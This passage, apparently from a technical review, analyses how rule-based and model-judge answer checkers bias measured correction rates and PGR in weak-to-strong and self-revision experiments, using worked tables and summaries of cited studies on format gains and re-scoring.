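*From Accuracy to Robustness* repeated its test on WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset with questions from subjects such as physics and finance. The three checkers again accepted almost no wrong answers, but they rejected 42%, 53% and 65% of the correct ones. The next table applies these rejection rates to both models, assuming independent errors, no false positives and the usual student with $c = 0.30$ and $r = 0.90$.

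| Checker | $\beta$ | $\varphi$, $s=0.60$ | Measured rate, $s=0.60$ | Measured rate, $s=0.90$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Math | 42% | 39% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Math-Verify | 53% | 44% | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| verl | 65% | 49% | 0.21 | 0.28 |

With the 60% supervisor, the Qwen-Math checker gives almost exactly the right correction rate even though it rejects 42% of correct answers. With the 90% supervisor, the verl checker gives a rate close to the right one even though it rejects 65% of correct answers. In both cases, false corrections happen to offset the real ones that the checker misses, so a plausible correction rate is not evidence that the checker works.

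## Tests of model judges

Model judges can reduce the false negatives of rule-based checkers because they can recognise equivalent answers that no rule covers. But they also tend to accept more wrong answers than rules do, and these false positives distort an experiment's counts in different ways. A judge's error rate depends heavily on the information it is given and whether its developers trained it for checking.

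### How a judge reaches a verdict

A judge can write out its comparison before giving a verdict. In one example in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the reference answer was $\pi/4$ and the answer being checked was 45°. A DeepSeek model multiplied 45 by $\pi/180$, obtained $\pi/4$ and accepted the answer.

Its prompt contained only the reference and the extracted answer, omitting the question to reduce overthinking. But whether two answers are equivalent sometimes depends on the question. Zhao, Shi and Shi (*AutoVerifier*, 2026) give the example of $1+3.14$ and $1+\pi$. The first is wrong if the problem requires an exact value, but it may be acceptable in an applied problem where a rounded $\pi$ is expected.

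Judging a solution without the reference answer is harder because it may require solving the problem, while a judge with the reference only has to compare two answers. A judge without the reference is not affected by errors in it, but can misgrade solutions to problems that are too hard for it.

Some judges are general-purpose models prompted with instructions, while others are trained on examples of verdicts. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on answers and verdicts from Gemini 2.0. Their checker reads the question, the reference and the extracted answer, writes out its reasoning and ends with true or false. It accepted 4.9 N·m when the reference was 4.9 J, and it accepted the three coordinates of a line when the reference also labelled them $x$, $y$ and $z$. A rule-based checker rejected both answers.

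### Judging only what the rules rejected

*From Accuracy to Robustness* tested judges on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B that the rule-based checker Math-Verify had rejected. The next table shows averages over four mathematics datasets, treating GPT-4o's labels as correct. Recall is the share of wrongly rejected answers that the judge accepted, and precision is the share of the judge's acceptances that were right.

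| Judge | Type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Prompted | 66% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Prompted | 79% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompted | 84% | 51% |
| xVerify-3B | Trained | 90% | 78% |
| Ma and colleagues' checker | Trained | 90% | 86% |

The prompted judges missed 41–49% of the correct answers. Their precision looks poor partly because only about 17% of the answers in this test were correct. For example, the DeepSeek judge accepted about 3% of the wrong answers, but its precision was 79%.

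This test matches a two-stage checker, in which the rules go first and the judge sees only the answers they reject. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$ be the error rates of the rules. Among the answers that the rules reject, suppose that the judge accepts a share $a$ of the incorrect ones and rejects a share $b$ of the correct ones. The error rates of the whole checker are

$$\beta_2 = \beta_1 b, \qquad \alpha_2 = \alpha_1 + (1-\alpha_1)\,a.$$

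Since $b$ is at most 1 and $a$ is at least 0, adding the judge can only lower $\beta$ and raise $\alpha$, if it changes them at all. The judge never reviews answers the rules accept, so it cannot correct the rules' false positives, such as accepting 10,001 for 10,000.

Adding DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the second stage raised average recall from 93% to 96%. The paper puts the two-stage design's precision above 98%, but on Skywork-OR1, the hardest dataset for the rules, adding this judge lowered precision from 98.8% to 95.4%. If the answering model was right on about 64% of those questions, as the earlier estimate suggests, $\alpha$ rose from about 2% to 8%.

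The next table applies the Skywork-OR1 error rates to the running example of 1,000 questions, 60% of which the supervisor gets right. It assumes independent errors and the same rates for both models. The trained judge is Ma and colleagues' checker.

| | Rules only | Rules, then prompted 1.5B judge | Rules, then trained 1.5B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 12.3% | 9.7% | 2.4% |
| $\alpha$ (estimated) | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.5% |
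| Real supervisor mistakes missed, of 400 | 8 | 31 | 14 |
| Spurious errors | 74 | 58 | 14 |
| Real corrections counted, of 120 | 103 | 100 | 113 |
| Spurious errors counted as corrections | 58 | 48 | 13 |
| Student failures counted as corrections | 5 | 20 | 9 |
| **Measured correction rate** (true value 0.30) | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| **The same with a 90% supervisor** | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

With rules alone, most false corrections come from spurious errors. The prompted judge removes 10 of these false corrections but adds 15 by accepting wrong answers from the student. It also misses 31 real supervisor mistakes, which shrinks the rate's denominator. The measured correction rate therefore moves further from the true rate, even though $\beta$ has fallen. The trained judge brings the measured rate closer to the true one because it removes most of the spurious errors and adds few false positives.

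The estimates of $\alpha$ are rough because they depend on the answering model's estimated accuracy. The labels are also imperfect. GPT-4o and the human annotators agreed on Skywork-OR1 with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.97, so differences of a point or two between checkers may reflect labelling errors.

### Agreement with a stronger model

Ma and colleagues also compared their checker with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted. The questions came from many subjects, including physics, chemistry and finance. Their checker agreed with Gemini on 78.7% of the answers, while a rule-based checker built on Math-Verify agreed on only 22.2%. The rule-based checker did worst on lists and text. It also failed on some multiple-choice questions where a model had written out the option instead of giving its letter.

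If Gemini's acceptances were all correct, these figures imply a $\beta$ of 21.3% for the trained checker and 77.8% for the rules. They don't measure $\alpha$, because the sample contains no answers that Gemini rejected, so a checker that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

The comparison also favours the trained checker, which learned from Gemini's verdicts and may have learned Gemini's mistakes too. On the mathematics datasets in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the same checker had a $\beta$ of only 2–4% when used alone. Answers in other subjects are probably harder to compare, but the checker may also have been right to reject some answers that Gemini accepted.

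Even a large reduction in $\beta$ can make the measured correction rate less accurate. If there were no false positives and errors were independent, the rules would give measured rates of 0.14 for the 60% supervisor and 0.18 for the 90% one, while the trained checker would give 0.35 and 0.55. The true rate is 0.30, so the trained checker is much more accurate than the rules with the weaker supervisor but less accurate with the stronger one. The rules reject so many of the student's answers that they exclude most false corrections along with most real ones. The trained checker accepts more answers, so it counts more of both.

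### Disputed verdicts

Part of a judge's apparent error rate comes from the labels used to test it, and Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence of how large this part can be. Their system first runs a set of code modules that can each accept an answer, reject it or abstain. It sends the question, reference and answer to GPT-5.4-Mini only if every module abstains. Because the code can reject answers, this design can lower $\alpha$, unlike one that sends only rejections to a judge. The drawback is that the model never checks correct answers that the code rejects.

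On four benchmarks of checker accuracy, the system agreed with the labels 93% of the time on average. GPT-5.4-Mini alone, with the benchmarks' standard prompts, agreed 91% of the time, and Math-Verify 66%. All 2,665 decisions made by the code modules matched the labels.

Zhao and colleagues then analysed 80 of the remaining disagreements by hand and attributed 53 to annotation problems or ambiguity and 27 to the checker. If these 80 are typical, checker errors account for about a third of the disagreements, so the checker's true error rate would be between 2% and 3% instead of 7%.

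This is probably somewhat optimistic, because an analysis of disagreements misses cases where the checker and the label are wrong in the same way. An ambiguous case also does not show that the checker was right. Researchers who decide an ambiguous case in the student's favor should apply the same standard to the supervisor's answer. Otherwise, a change of standard could look like a correction.

### Lenient and strict judges

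The judge tested by Cai and colleagues was far less accurate, with 168 false positives and 81 false negatives in 500 answers. They do not report the number of correct answers alongside these counts, and that number is needed to calculate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ exactly.

The counts still set lower limits on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. At least 81 answers were correct, so at most 419 were incorrect and $\alpha$ was at least 168/419, or 40%. At least 168 were incorrect, so at most 332 were correct and $\beta$ was at least 81/332, or 24%. If about 312 answers were correct, as estimated earlier, $\alpha$ would be 89% and $\beta$ would be 26%.

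With those estimated rates and the 60% supervisor, the usual student would have a measured correction rate of 0.78. A student that corrected nothing would have a rate of 0.79, because the judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one.

A likely reason for the poor result is that the judge had no reference answer. Cai and colleagues describe its input as the problem and the model's solution, and the judge they name has only 1.5 billion parameters. It would have had to check solutions to problems that it might not have been able to solve.

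Their training experiments also suggest that the judge was unreliable. They trained four models with reinforcement learning, and all four scored lower on average when the judge alone supplied the rewards than when the rules did. Three of the four still scored lower than with rules alone when the judge rechecked about a tenth of the answers the rules rejected. *From Accuracy to Robustness*, by contrast, reports a gain of 2.3 points from a two-stage checker whose judge saw the reference answer. These results concern training rewards, but they fit the calculation above, in which the benefit of a second stage depends on how many wrong answers its judge accepts.

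Gupta and Joshi conclude from Cai and colleagues' counts and other evidence that model judges lean towards accepting answers, though they note exceptions. Some judges even accept responses with no content.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is an exception. When it judged all the answers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, including those that the rules would have accepted, it rejected 22–28% of the correct ones, and its precision was 95–99%. On Skywork-OR1, its $\beta$ was 28% and its estimated $\alpha$ was only 7%. The paper's explanation is that small models can overthink straightforward cases.

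This same prompted judge raised the measured correction rate when it ran after the rules. It was strict overall, but the rules had already accepted many of the easy answers it would have rejected, so its strictness did little harm, while its false positives remained. A judge's error rates on all answers therefore poorly predict its effect on a two-stage checker.

### Stronger models and harder questions for judges

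In Fiedler's comparison, a judge's $J$ differed between two answering models. The judge tests in *From Accuracy to Robustness* cannot show whether a difference in model strength causes this, because all the answers came from a single model. They do suggest that $\beta$ depends on the questions. The trained checker's $\beta$ was 1.7% on MATH and 4.2% on the harder Skywork-OR1, while the prompted DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's was 5.8% on MATH and 11.8% on Skywork-OR1.

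Overall accuracy is less informative about the effect of difficulty. Zhao and colleagues report that xVerify-8B, a trained 8-billion-parameter judge, had 92% accuracy on the VerifyBench benchmark and 83% on its harder version. But the accuracy of exact match rose from 51% to 71%, probably because the harder version contains more wrong answers and exact match rejects almost every answer. Comparing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would avoid this problem.

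The clearest result on model strength comes from a study described by Gupta and Joshi, in which the judge did not see the reference. The judge rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger, so $\alpha$ rose from 32% to 83%. One plausible reason is that strong models support their wrong answers with more convincing reasoning. They also tend to fail on harder problems, which the judge may be unable to solve.

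In a weak-to-strong experiment, this would inflate the student's measured correction rate. The judge would mark many of the weak supervisor's wrong answers as wrong, which puts those questions in the denominator. It would then accept many of the strong student's wrong answers to the same questions, adding them to the numerator as corrections even when the student had only replaced one mistake with another.

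These figures would have the largest effect if $\alpha$ were 32% on the supervisor's answers and 83% on the student's. The table assumes these rates, $\beta = 0.10$, independent errors, the 60% supervisor and a retention rate of 0.90.

| | True correction rate 0.30 | True correction rate 0 |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ is 32% for both models | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| $\alpha$ is 32% for the supervisor, 83% for the student | 0.86 | 0.84 |

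In the second row, a student that corrected nothing scores almost as high as one that corrected 30% of the mistakes. Most pairs of models would probably differ by less. With a true correction rate of 0.30, raising $\alpha$ on the student's answers by ten percentage points raises the measured rate by about six points.

PGR is also biased, because the checker's error rates for the supervisor no longer match those for the other two models. If the ceiling model's $\alpha$ is also 83%, the measured PGR in this example is 0.96, while the true value is 0.30.

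Question difficulty could have the opposite effect. Gupta and Joshi report that the same judge rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% in the easiest. Supervisors make more of their mistakes on hard problems, so the judge might reject many of the student's real corrections. It would also wrongly reject few of the supervisor's correct answers, since most of these are likely to be on easy problems. Both effects would lower the measured correction rate. The rate could still be too high if $\alpha$ on the student's answers is high enough for wrongly accepted answers to outnumber the real corrections that the judge missed.

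For checkers that see the reference, Gupta and Joshi treat it as only a hypothesis that errors change as models improve. A judge that compares a short extracted answer with a reference does not read the student's reasoning, so persuasive but mistaken reasoning cannot influence it. Stronger models might still write wrong answers that are closer to the reference, and it is unclear how much this would raise $\alpha$.

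## Experiments that score the same outputs in two ways

To tell from a checker's error rates how much it distorts a comparison between two models, we also need to know how its errors are distributed across the models' answers. Researchers who have stored the models' outputs can measure the distortion more directly by scoring them with two checkers and calculating the gain from one model to the other under each. Both checkers score the same answers, so any difference between the two gains comes from the measurement.

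The choice of checker can greatly change measured accuracy, even on the same outputs. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one stored set of Qwen3-8B responses to GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, using three rules for finding the final answer. Accuracy was 90.4% when the rule took the last number in the response, 87.9% when it took the number after four hash signs, and 54.6% when it looked for certain phrases or an equals sign.

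A checker that reads only one answer format distorts the measured gain when one model uses that format more often than the other. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) compares a trained model with its base model (the model before this training) on 4,499 MATH problems. The strict checker reads only answers in a LaTeX box. The second checker also reads answers outside a box if the response did not hit the token limit. The trained model gained 2.51 points under the strict checker and 1.25 under the second. The whole difference between the two gains comes from the 668 problems on which the base model had not boxed an answer.

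Re-scoring alone doesn't show which gain is more accurate. The second checker might recover correct answers that the first one missed, or it might extract numbers that the model didn't give as its answer.

### First and second answers from one model

*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) studied self-revision, in which a model answers a question, reviews its answer and may change it. The first answer corresponds to the supervisor's and the second to the student's. The repair rate (the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects) corresponds to the correction rate, and the change in accuracy corresponds to the numerator of PGR.

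Many responses contained no answer that the program could read, often because the model ran out of tokens, and the program scored them as wrong. When a readable correct answer followed an unreadable one, the model appeared to have repaired a mistake, although it might have had the right answer all along. Chen and colleagues therefore split the change in accuracy, $\Delta$, into three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
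\Delta_{\text{content}} &= P(\text{both readable, wrong then right}) - P(\text{both readable, right then wrong}),\\
\Delta_{\text{recovered}} &= P(\text{first unreadable, second right}),\\
\Delta_{\text{lost}} &= -P(\text{first right, second unreadable}).
\end{aligned}$$

The three parts add up to exactly $\Delta$. Questions with two unreadable answers count as wrong both times and contribute nothing.

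On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, revision raised the accuracy of the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model by 8.0 points. Recovered answers added 10.7 points, lost answers subtracted 0.3, and the content part subtracted 2.3, so the score rose even though revision made the model's readable answers worse. The 9-billion-parameter model had the largest gain in the main experiments, 14.5 points on MMLU, but the content part contributed only 0.7 of those points.

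The main experiments covered 29 combinations of model and task. In 12 of these, at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, and the two readability parts together were usually larger than the content part. One exception was the 4-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers. The model gained 3.3 points, and 3.0 of them came from content, so a second look did improve its answers.

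Chen and colleagues warn against treating the content part as the effect of revision on reasoning. The content part is calculated only from questions where both answers are readable, and readability depends partly on the revision itself, so these questions are selected on an outcome. For instance, if long revisions of hard problems tend to run out of tokens, those problems drop out and the repair rate is measured on the easier ones. For one much larger model, both answers were readable on only 51% of the MMLU questions. The content part was zero on those questions, but this is weak evidence about the other 49%.

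*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* avoids this selection in its MATH comparison by grouping problems only by the base model's response, which later training cannot change. A weak-to-strong experiment could likewise group questions by whether the supervisor's answer was readable.

### Prompts that reverse the sign

Chen and colleagues also ran eight combinations of model and task with two sets of prompts. The original prompts included a placeholder for the answer, which models sometimes copied instead of filling in. These prompts also encouraged models to write a second complete solution, and models often hit the token limit before reaching an answer. The repaired prompts gave worked examples, asked for a short revision and allowed more tokens.

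The measured effect of revision changed sign in four of the eight combinations. The table gives the changes in percentage points, where the content part is the total minus the readability parts.

| Qwen3.5 model and task | Original prompts: total | Original prompts: content | Repaired prompts: total | Repaired prompts: content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, GSM8K | −9.0 | +1.3 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 4B, GSM8K | −6.8 | −0.3 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
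| 2B, MMLU | −5.3 | +0.4 | +8.0 | −2.3 |
| 0.8B, ARC | +0.7 | +4.4 | −4.0 | −4.7 |

In the first three rows, the result reversed because of which answers were unreadable. With the original prompts, the second answers were often unreadable, so revision seemed harmful. With the repaired prompts, most of the remaining unreadable answers were first answers, so revision seemed to help on MMLU.

The last row, on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, does not fit this explanation, because the content part reverses and the readability parts move the other way. Chen and colleagues write that the format effect tracks the total in every row, but it does not in this one. The ARC figures from the original prompts are doubtful, because the program sometimes mistook a stray letter in the reasoning for the answer. In two of those runs, when the model was asked to state its final answer, it gave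 the extracted letter less than half the time.

The two sets of prompts produced different outputs, so the comparison involved more than re-scoring. The repaired prompts may have changed the models' reasoning as well as their formatting.

### Forcing a readable answer

To separate the two, Chen and colleagues kept the text of both responses fixed and added a short request for the final answer. The model could then write only a valid option letter or, for arithmetic, a number, so every answer was readable. If unreadable answers caused the whole gap between the total change and its content part, the change measured from these answers should equal the content part.

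For the 9-billion-parameter model on MMLU, the original change was 14.5 points, and the content part was 0.8 points in this analysis. Forcing readable answers reduced the change to 5.3 points, so the gap between the change and the content part shrank by 67%, from 13.7 points to 4.5.

Among the six reported combinations in which at least 8% of first answers were unreadable, the gap closed by a median of 71%, with a range of 55% to 85%. Chen and colleagues give the same median but count eight such combinations, and they say that the gap closed completely in two of them. The two complete closures were on ARC, where 4.8% and 6.3% of first answers were unreadable, both below 8%.

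The remaining gap may exist because the content part misses real improvements on questions whose first answer was unreadable, or because asking for a final answer leads the model to one it had not yet reached. Chen and colleagues do not choose between these explanations. They acknowledge that a forced answer is a new response and cannot prove what the model would have answered originally.

One of their checks re-scored the same readable MATH answers with a computer algebra system instead of string comparison. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the grade changed from wrong to right on 92 of 326 questions, but the content part of the gain stayed the same to three decimal places. The model had changed only three of its answers, so string comparison usually made the same error on both the original and the final answer.

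The accuracy gain can be the same under both graders while the correction rate differs, as expected when checker errors are shared. The reported figures imply that the model repaired two mistakes under either grader, but the string comparison counts about 92 more answers as mistakes than the algebra system does. Dividing the two repairs by this larger total gives a lower correction rate.

### Reinforcement learning and the answer box

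A similar dispute concerns reinforcement learning that uses a checker's verdicts as rewards. Researchers compare a base model with the trained model, which may have learned to write answers in the form the checker accepts.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven papers in their essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They found that most reported much lower accuracy for the base model than official releases or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored below the base model's accuracy in those other evaluations. One of the papers had reported gains of 16.4 points from rewarding only the format of answers and 28.8 points from rewarding correct answers.

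The comparison by Chandak and colleagues cannot isolate the checker's effect, because the evaluations also differed in prompts, sampling settings and token limits. A better evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores too. Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release individual outputs, which would let others score both models again.

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) scored newly generated outputs from publicly released models twice, first with extractors (programs that find the final answer) copied from public code, and then with one common extractor that reads an answer in a box or after a phrase such as "the answer is". Lyu calls the part of the reported gain that disappears under the common extractor the format gain.

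The main result covers four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice tests outside the mathematics used for training. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors but 4.0 with the common extractor, so 82% of the reported gain was format gain. Among outputs whose answer the common extractor could read, 27% from the base models and 58% from the trained models contained a box. The box percentages include two further pairs, but the four main pairs show the same pattern.

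The result did not depend much on Lyu's extractor. The share was 77% when language models judged a sample of 2,720 responses without being shown which model wrote them, and 79% when the prompt called for a boxed answer. The headline share includes only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain. Including all comparisons with a non-zero gain lowers it to 75%.

The choice of public extractor mattered more. On one set of 500 ARC questions, the measured gain was 30.6 points with two extractors that read only boxes and 1.0 point with one that also reads letters in the text. With an extractor that looks for a line beginning "Answer:", there was a loss of 1.8 points. The common extractor gave a gain of 9.8 points, which was probably too high because it had missed 43 correct answers from the base model.

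These percentages describe gains on Lyu's outputs, using Lyu's prompts and choice of extractors. They are not estimates of how much of any published gain was due to format.

### Pairs with almost no format gain

Lyu found that trained models gave more correct answers in free-form mathematics, and that almost none of their measured gain came from formatting, even when the extractor read only boxed answers. Both the base and the trained models boxed at least 96% of the answers that the common extractor could read. Across eight comparisons, the average gain was 9.7 points with a box-only extractor and 9.6 with the common one.

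Other extractors underestimated improvement on the same kind of problem. Across seven comparisons, the average gain was 7.3 points with a rule that takes the last number in the response and 9.9 points with the common extractor. Extraction errors therefore don't always inflate the trained model's measured improvement.

Format gains can also occur on free-form questions. In one experiment in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026), a small model's measured accuracy on GSM8K rose by 64.3 points, from 11.1% to 75.4%, under a strict checker that required the answer to follow four hash signs. Under a second checker, which took the last number when there was no such answer, the gain on the same responses was only 4.6 points. The difference between the two studies probably comes from how often the base models already wrote answers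 in the required form.

The other contrary case is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and its successor trained with a different recipe, DAPO. Only 2.1% of the reported gain on multiple-choice tests was format gain, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Before generating the outputs, Lyu had said that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the main finding to models of 7 billion parameters and below. It is unclear from one pair whether model size, the training recipe or the base model caused the low share.

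When the prompt asked for a boxed answer, the 32-billion-parameter base model gave one in 99% of its outputs, so better formatting could add little to its score. The average gain was 6.4 points as reported and 5.8 points when scored with the common extractor.

Without that request, the near-zero format gain was partly a coincidence. One box-only extractor could parse at most 3% of the base model's answers and 12–19% of the trained model's, and scoring with it gave gains of 9.8 to 12.2 points. The common extractor could parse most of both models' answers, and scoring with it gave gains of 10.4 to 12.8 points. The gains were similar even though the two extractors led to different verdicts on most correct answers, so a re-scoring should compare verdicts question by question.

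A looser extractor can also fail. In a pilot with a Llama model, the common extractor showed a 19-point loss after training because training had moved many answers to places it did not search. Among the answers it could extract, the trained model was slightly more accurate than the base model, at 75.5% compared with 73.8%. A box-only extractor showed no change because it could not extract answers from either model.

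### How this applies to weak-to-strong training

If only the supervisor omits the box, its unreadable correct answers create false corrections, just as unreadable first answers do in self-revision.

The second set of answers is produced differently in each setting. In Lyu's pairs, the reward encouraged the successor to write answers that a checker could read. In self-revision, the model can see its first answer when it writes the second. A weak-to-strong student does not see the supervisor's answers to the test questions, but it may have trained on thousands of the supervisor's other answers and learned to omit the box. The checker would then make the same errors on both models' answers, which would produce false imitations instead.

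Chang and colleagues provide some evidence that students could learn a format this way. They fine-tuned copies of a model on two sets of 7,377 solutions that were identical except for the marker before the final answer. Before training, the model scored 56 points lower when asked to use hash signs than when asked for a box. The copy trained on solutions with hash signs scored 54 points higher with hash signs than with a box, while the copy trained on boxed answers still scored higher with a box.

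Changing the test prompt may not undo such a habit. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning that rewarded boxed answers, then asked them to use hash signs. The share of responses that used hash signs fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five training runs and rose by 2.5 points in the fifth.

How much of the supervisor's format a student inherits probably depends on how researchers prepare its training data. In one version of the method in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, the student trains on all of the weak model's written solutions, including wrong ones, so it could also learn to omit answer boxes. Another version keeps only solutions with a correct final answer. If the filter also removes correct solutions whose answers it can't read, the student trains only on readable ones, while the supervisor still omits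 boxes on the test. This would make false corrections more likely. Extracting the supervisor's answers and rewriting them in a standard form would cause a similar problem.

The 71% and 82% from these studies cannot be applied to weak-to-strong experiments with free-form answers. Both are fractions of changes in accuracy, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and neither study trained a student on a weaker model's answers.

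### A re-scoring experiment for weak-to-strong outputs

A re-scoring experiment could distinguish false corrections from inherited format without training any new models. Researchers would store the supervisor's and student's full test responses and score them with two checkers, one that extracts only boxed answers and one that also extracts unboxed answers from the text. They would then record which cell of the four-cell table each question falls into under each checker.

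The running example of 1,000 questions, with the 60% supervisor, $c = 0.30$ and $r = 0.90$, illustrates the possible results. Suppose the supervisor omits the box in 10% of its responses, whether right or wrong. The strict checker rejects any response without a box but makes no other errors, and the lenient checker makes none. The table compares a student that always uses a box, one that omits it on a random 10% of questions, and one that omits it on the same questions as the supervisor.

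| Strict checker's cell → lenient checker's cell | Always boxes | Omits at random | Omits on same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction → both right | 54 | 49 | 0 |
| Both wrong → both right | 0 | 5 | 54 |
| Both wrong → correction | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Both wrong → only supervisor right | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Only supervisor right → both right | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| **Questions that change cell** | 60 | 121 | 72 |
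| **Correction rate, strict checker** | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| **Correction rate, lenient checker** | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The first row counts false corrections, and the second counts cases where the strict checker rejected correct answers from both models. A student that always uses a box has entries only in the first row, while a student that omits boxes on the same questions as its supervisor has entries only in the second. The last two students both have a measured accuracy of 59.4% under the strict checker, so they can't be distinguished by accuracy or PGR.

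With real responses, a model may use the required format more often when it is right. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that strict accuracy roughly equals lenient accuracy multiplied by the share of responses with the required marker. This would hold exactly if using the marker were unrelated to being right. For the base model, however, strict accuracy was 5.0% and the product was 2.5%, so correct answers were about twice as likely as responses in general to have the marker. Some responses also stop at the token limit before stating any answer. No checker can recover an answer from them, so researchers should count them separately.

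People would then label a sample of the questions that changed cell, because the lenient checker can be wrong too. For a question that moves from "correction" to "both right", they need to read the supervisor's response. If the response gives the right answer, the student had nothing to correct. If the supervisor's solution is wrong and the checker matched a number in its working, the student's correction was real.

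In Chang and colleagues' procedure, two annotators first recorded the answer that each response committed to, without seeing the reference or knowing which model wrote the response, and only then judged whether it was correct. This order prevents annotators from choosing whichever number matches the reference when a response contains more than one. In 67 of 500 responses from one of the trained models, the right answer was in a box and a wrong one followed the hash signs.

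Hand-labelling only the questions that change cell would miss errors that both checkers make, such as those caused by a wrong reference answer. Medical researchers use a similar procedure, called discrepancy analysis, in which only patients with conflicting results receive a further test. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of such methods, says that researchers typically advise against it because it gives biased estimates. The hand-labelled sample should therefore include some questions that stayed in the same cell.

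That second group needs a fairly large sample. For the student that always uses a box, 940 questions stay in the same cell. If annotators checked 30 of them and found no errors, the error rate could still be nearly 10%, or about 90 questions, which is more than the 60 that changed cell. Checking 300 without finding an error would lower that upper limit to about 9 questions.

Chang and colleagues labelled 625 responses, including some on which their checkers agreed, with at most 30 per model from each combination of verdicts. For the small model with the measured gain of 64.3 points, the gain estimated from human labels was between 2 and 5 points, with a 95% interval from −27 to +30. The strict checker's figure was therefore too high, but the interval is too wide to show whether the model improved at all.

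Even with good labels, re-scoring cannot show why the student and supervisor omit boxes on the same questions. The questions themselves might lead both to do so. The ceiling model can again serve as a baseline. A more direct test would train two students on the same supervisor answers, with every answer boxed for one student and unboxed for the other. If students inherit the format, a box-only checker should reject far more correct answers from the student trained without boxes, while a checker that reads both forms should score the two students about the same.

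## Checkers used in published weak-to-strong experiments

Most published weak-to-strong studies report accuracy or a recovered gap, and few count corrected or copied mistakes. Checker errors can still affect their results, because several use a checker to choose the student's training data as well as to score its answers. None of the studies described here reports $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for its own checker, so the directions of bias below are inferences from how each experiment works.

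### Scoring and filtering

A checker that only scores test answers doesn't affect the student, so if it makes mistakes, researchers can get the right correction rate by scoring the stored answers again with a better checker. A checker that filters the supervisor's answers before training also changes what the student learns. Re-scoring would then give the right rate for that student, but researchers would have to train again to find the rate for a student trained on perfectly filtered answers.

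The damage depends on which answers the filter keeps. The next table shows the results of applying the checker from the worked example ($\alpha = 0.02$, $\beta = 0.10$) to the supervisor's answers on 1,000 training questions.

| | 60% supervisor | 90% supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers | 548 | 812 |
| Share of these that are wrong | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Rejected answers | 452 | 188 |
| Share of these that are correct | 13% | 48% |

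The checker rejects a tenth of correct answers. Training on rejected answers therefore carries a much higher risk of contamination than training on accepted ones, which is fairly safe.

But the correct answers that a filter removes may share a trait, such as a missing answer box. In the earlier re-scoring example, the 60% supervisor omitted the box on 10% of questions. Suppose one student trains on all the supervisor's answers and omits the box on the same questions, while another trains only on the boxed answers and always uses a box. Both students have a true accuracy of 66%, and the ceiling model, which also uses boxes, has 80%. The next table shows how a box-only checker would score them.

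| Student's training data | Correction rate: true | Correction rate: measured | PGR: true | PGR: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All supervisor answers | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Boxed answers only | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Filtering appears to more than double the performance gap recovered (PGR), although the students trained with and without it are equally accurate. Several studies below report this comparison as their main result.

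### Two-option tasks and chess puzzles

In Burns and colleagues' two-option language tasks, larger students agreed less often with their supervisor's mistakes, so they corrected more of them. Checker errors are very unlikely in these tasks because the checker only compares two labels.

Wrong labels in the datasets could still matter, because when a student and its supervisor both give the correct answer, a wrong label makes the student appear to have copied a mistake. Larger students are right more often, so label errors would have hidden part of the fall in agreement. The real fall was probably at least as large as the reported one.

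The chess task required a written answer, but Burns and colleagues compared only the first move with the recorded best move. Chess moves have a standard notation, which avoids most of the equivalence problems found in mathematics. The notation doesn't help when a position has two good moves and the dataset records only one.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) found signs of this problem in chess puzzles from Lichess. They trained a filter to predict which of a supervisor's moves were right, then trained students on the 50,000 moves it rated highest. Of these moves, 4.73% were wrong according to the dataset, but the chess engine Stockfish often rated them higher than the recorded moves. Replacing them with the recorded moves lowered the accuracy of all four students tested by 0.1 to 1.8 points, even though accuracy was also measured against recorded moves.

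The drops are small, but together with the engine's ratings they suggest that some of the supervisor's apparent mistakes were good moves. Counting good moves as mistakes can produce both false corrections and false imitations, as incomplete references do in mathematics.

### Filters built on reference answers

In their mathematics experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used different checkers at different stages. Their filter is a small neural network that uses the supervisor's internal activations at the last generated token (word fragment) to estimate the probability that the supervisor's answer is right. They trained it on MATH problems with known answers, using exact match to label the supervisor's answers as right or wrong.

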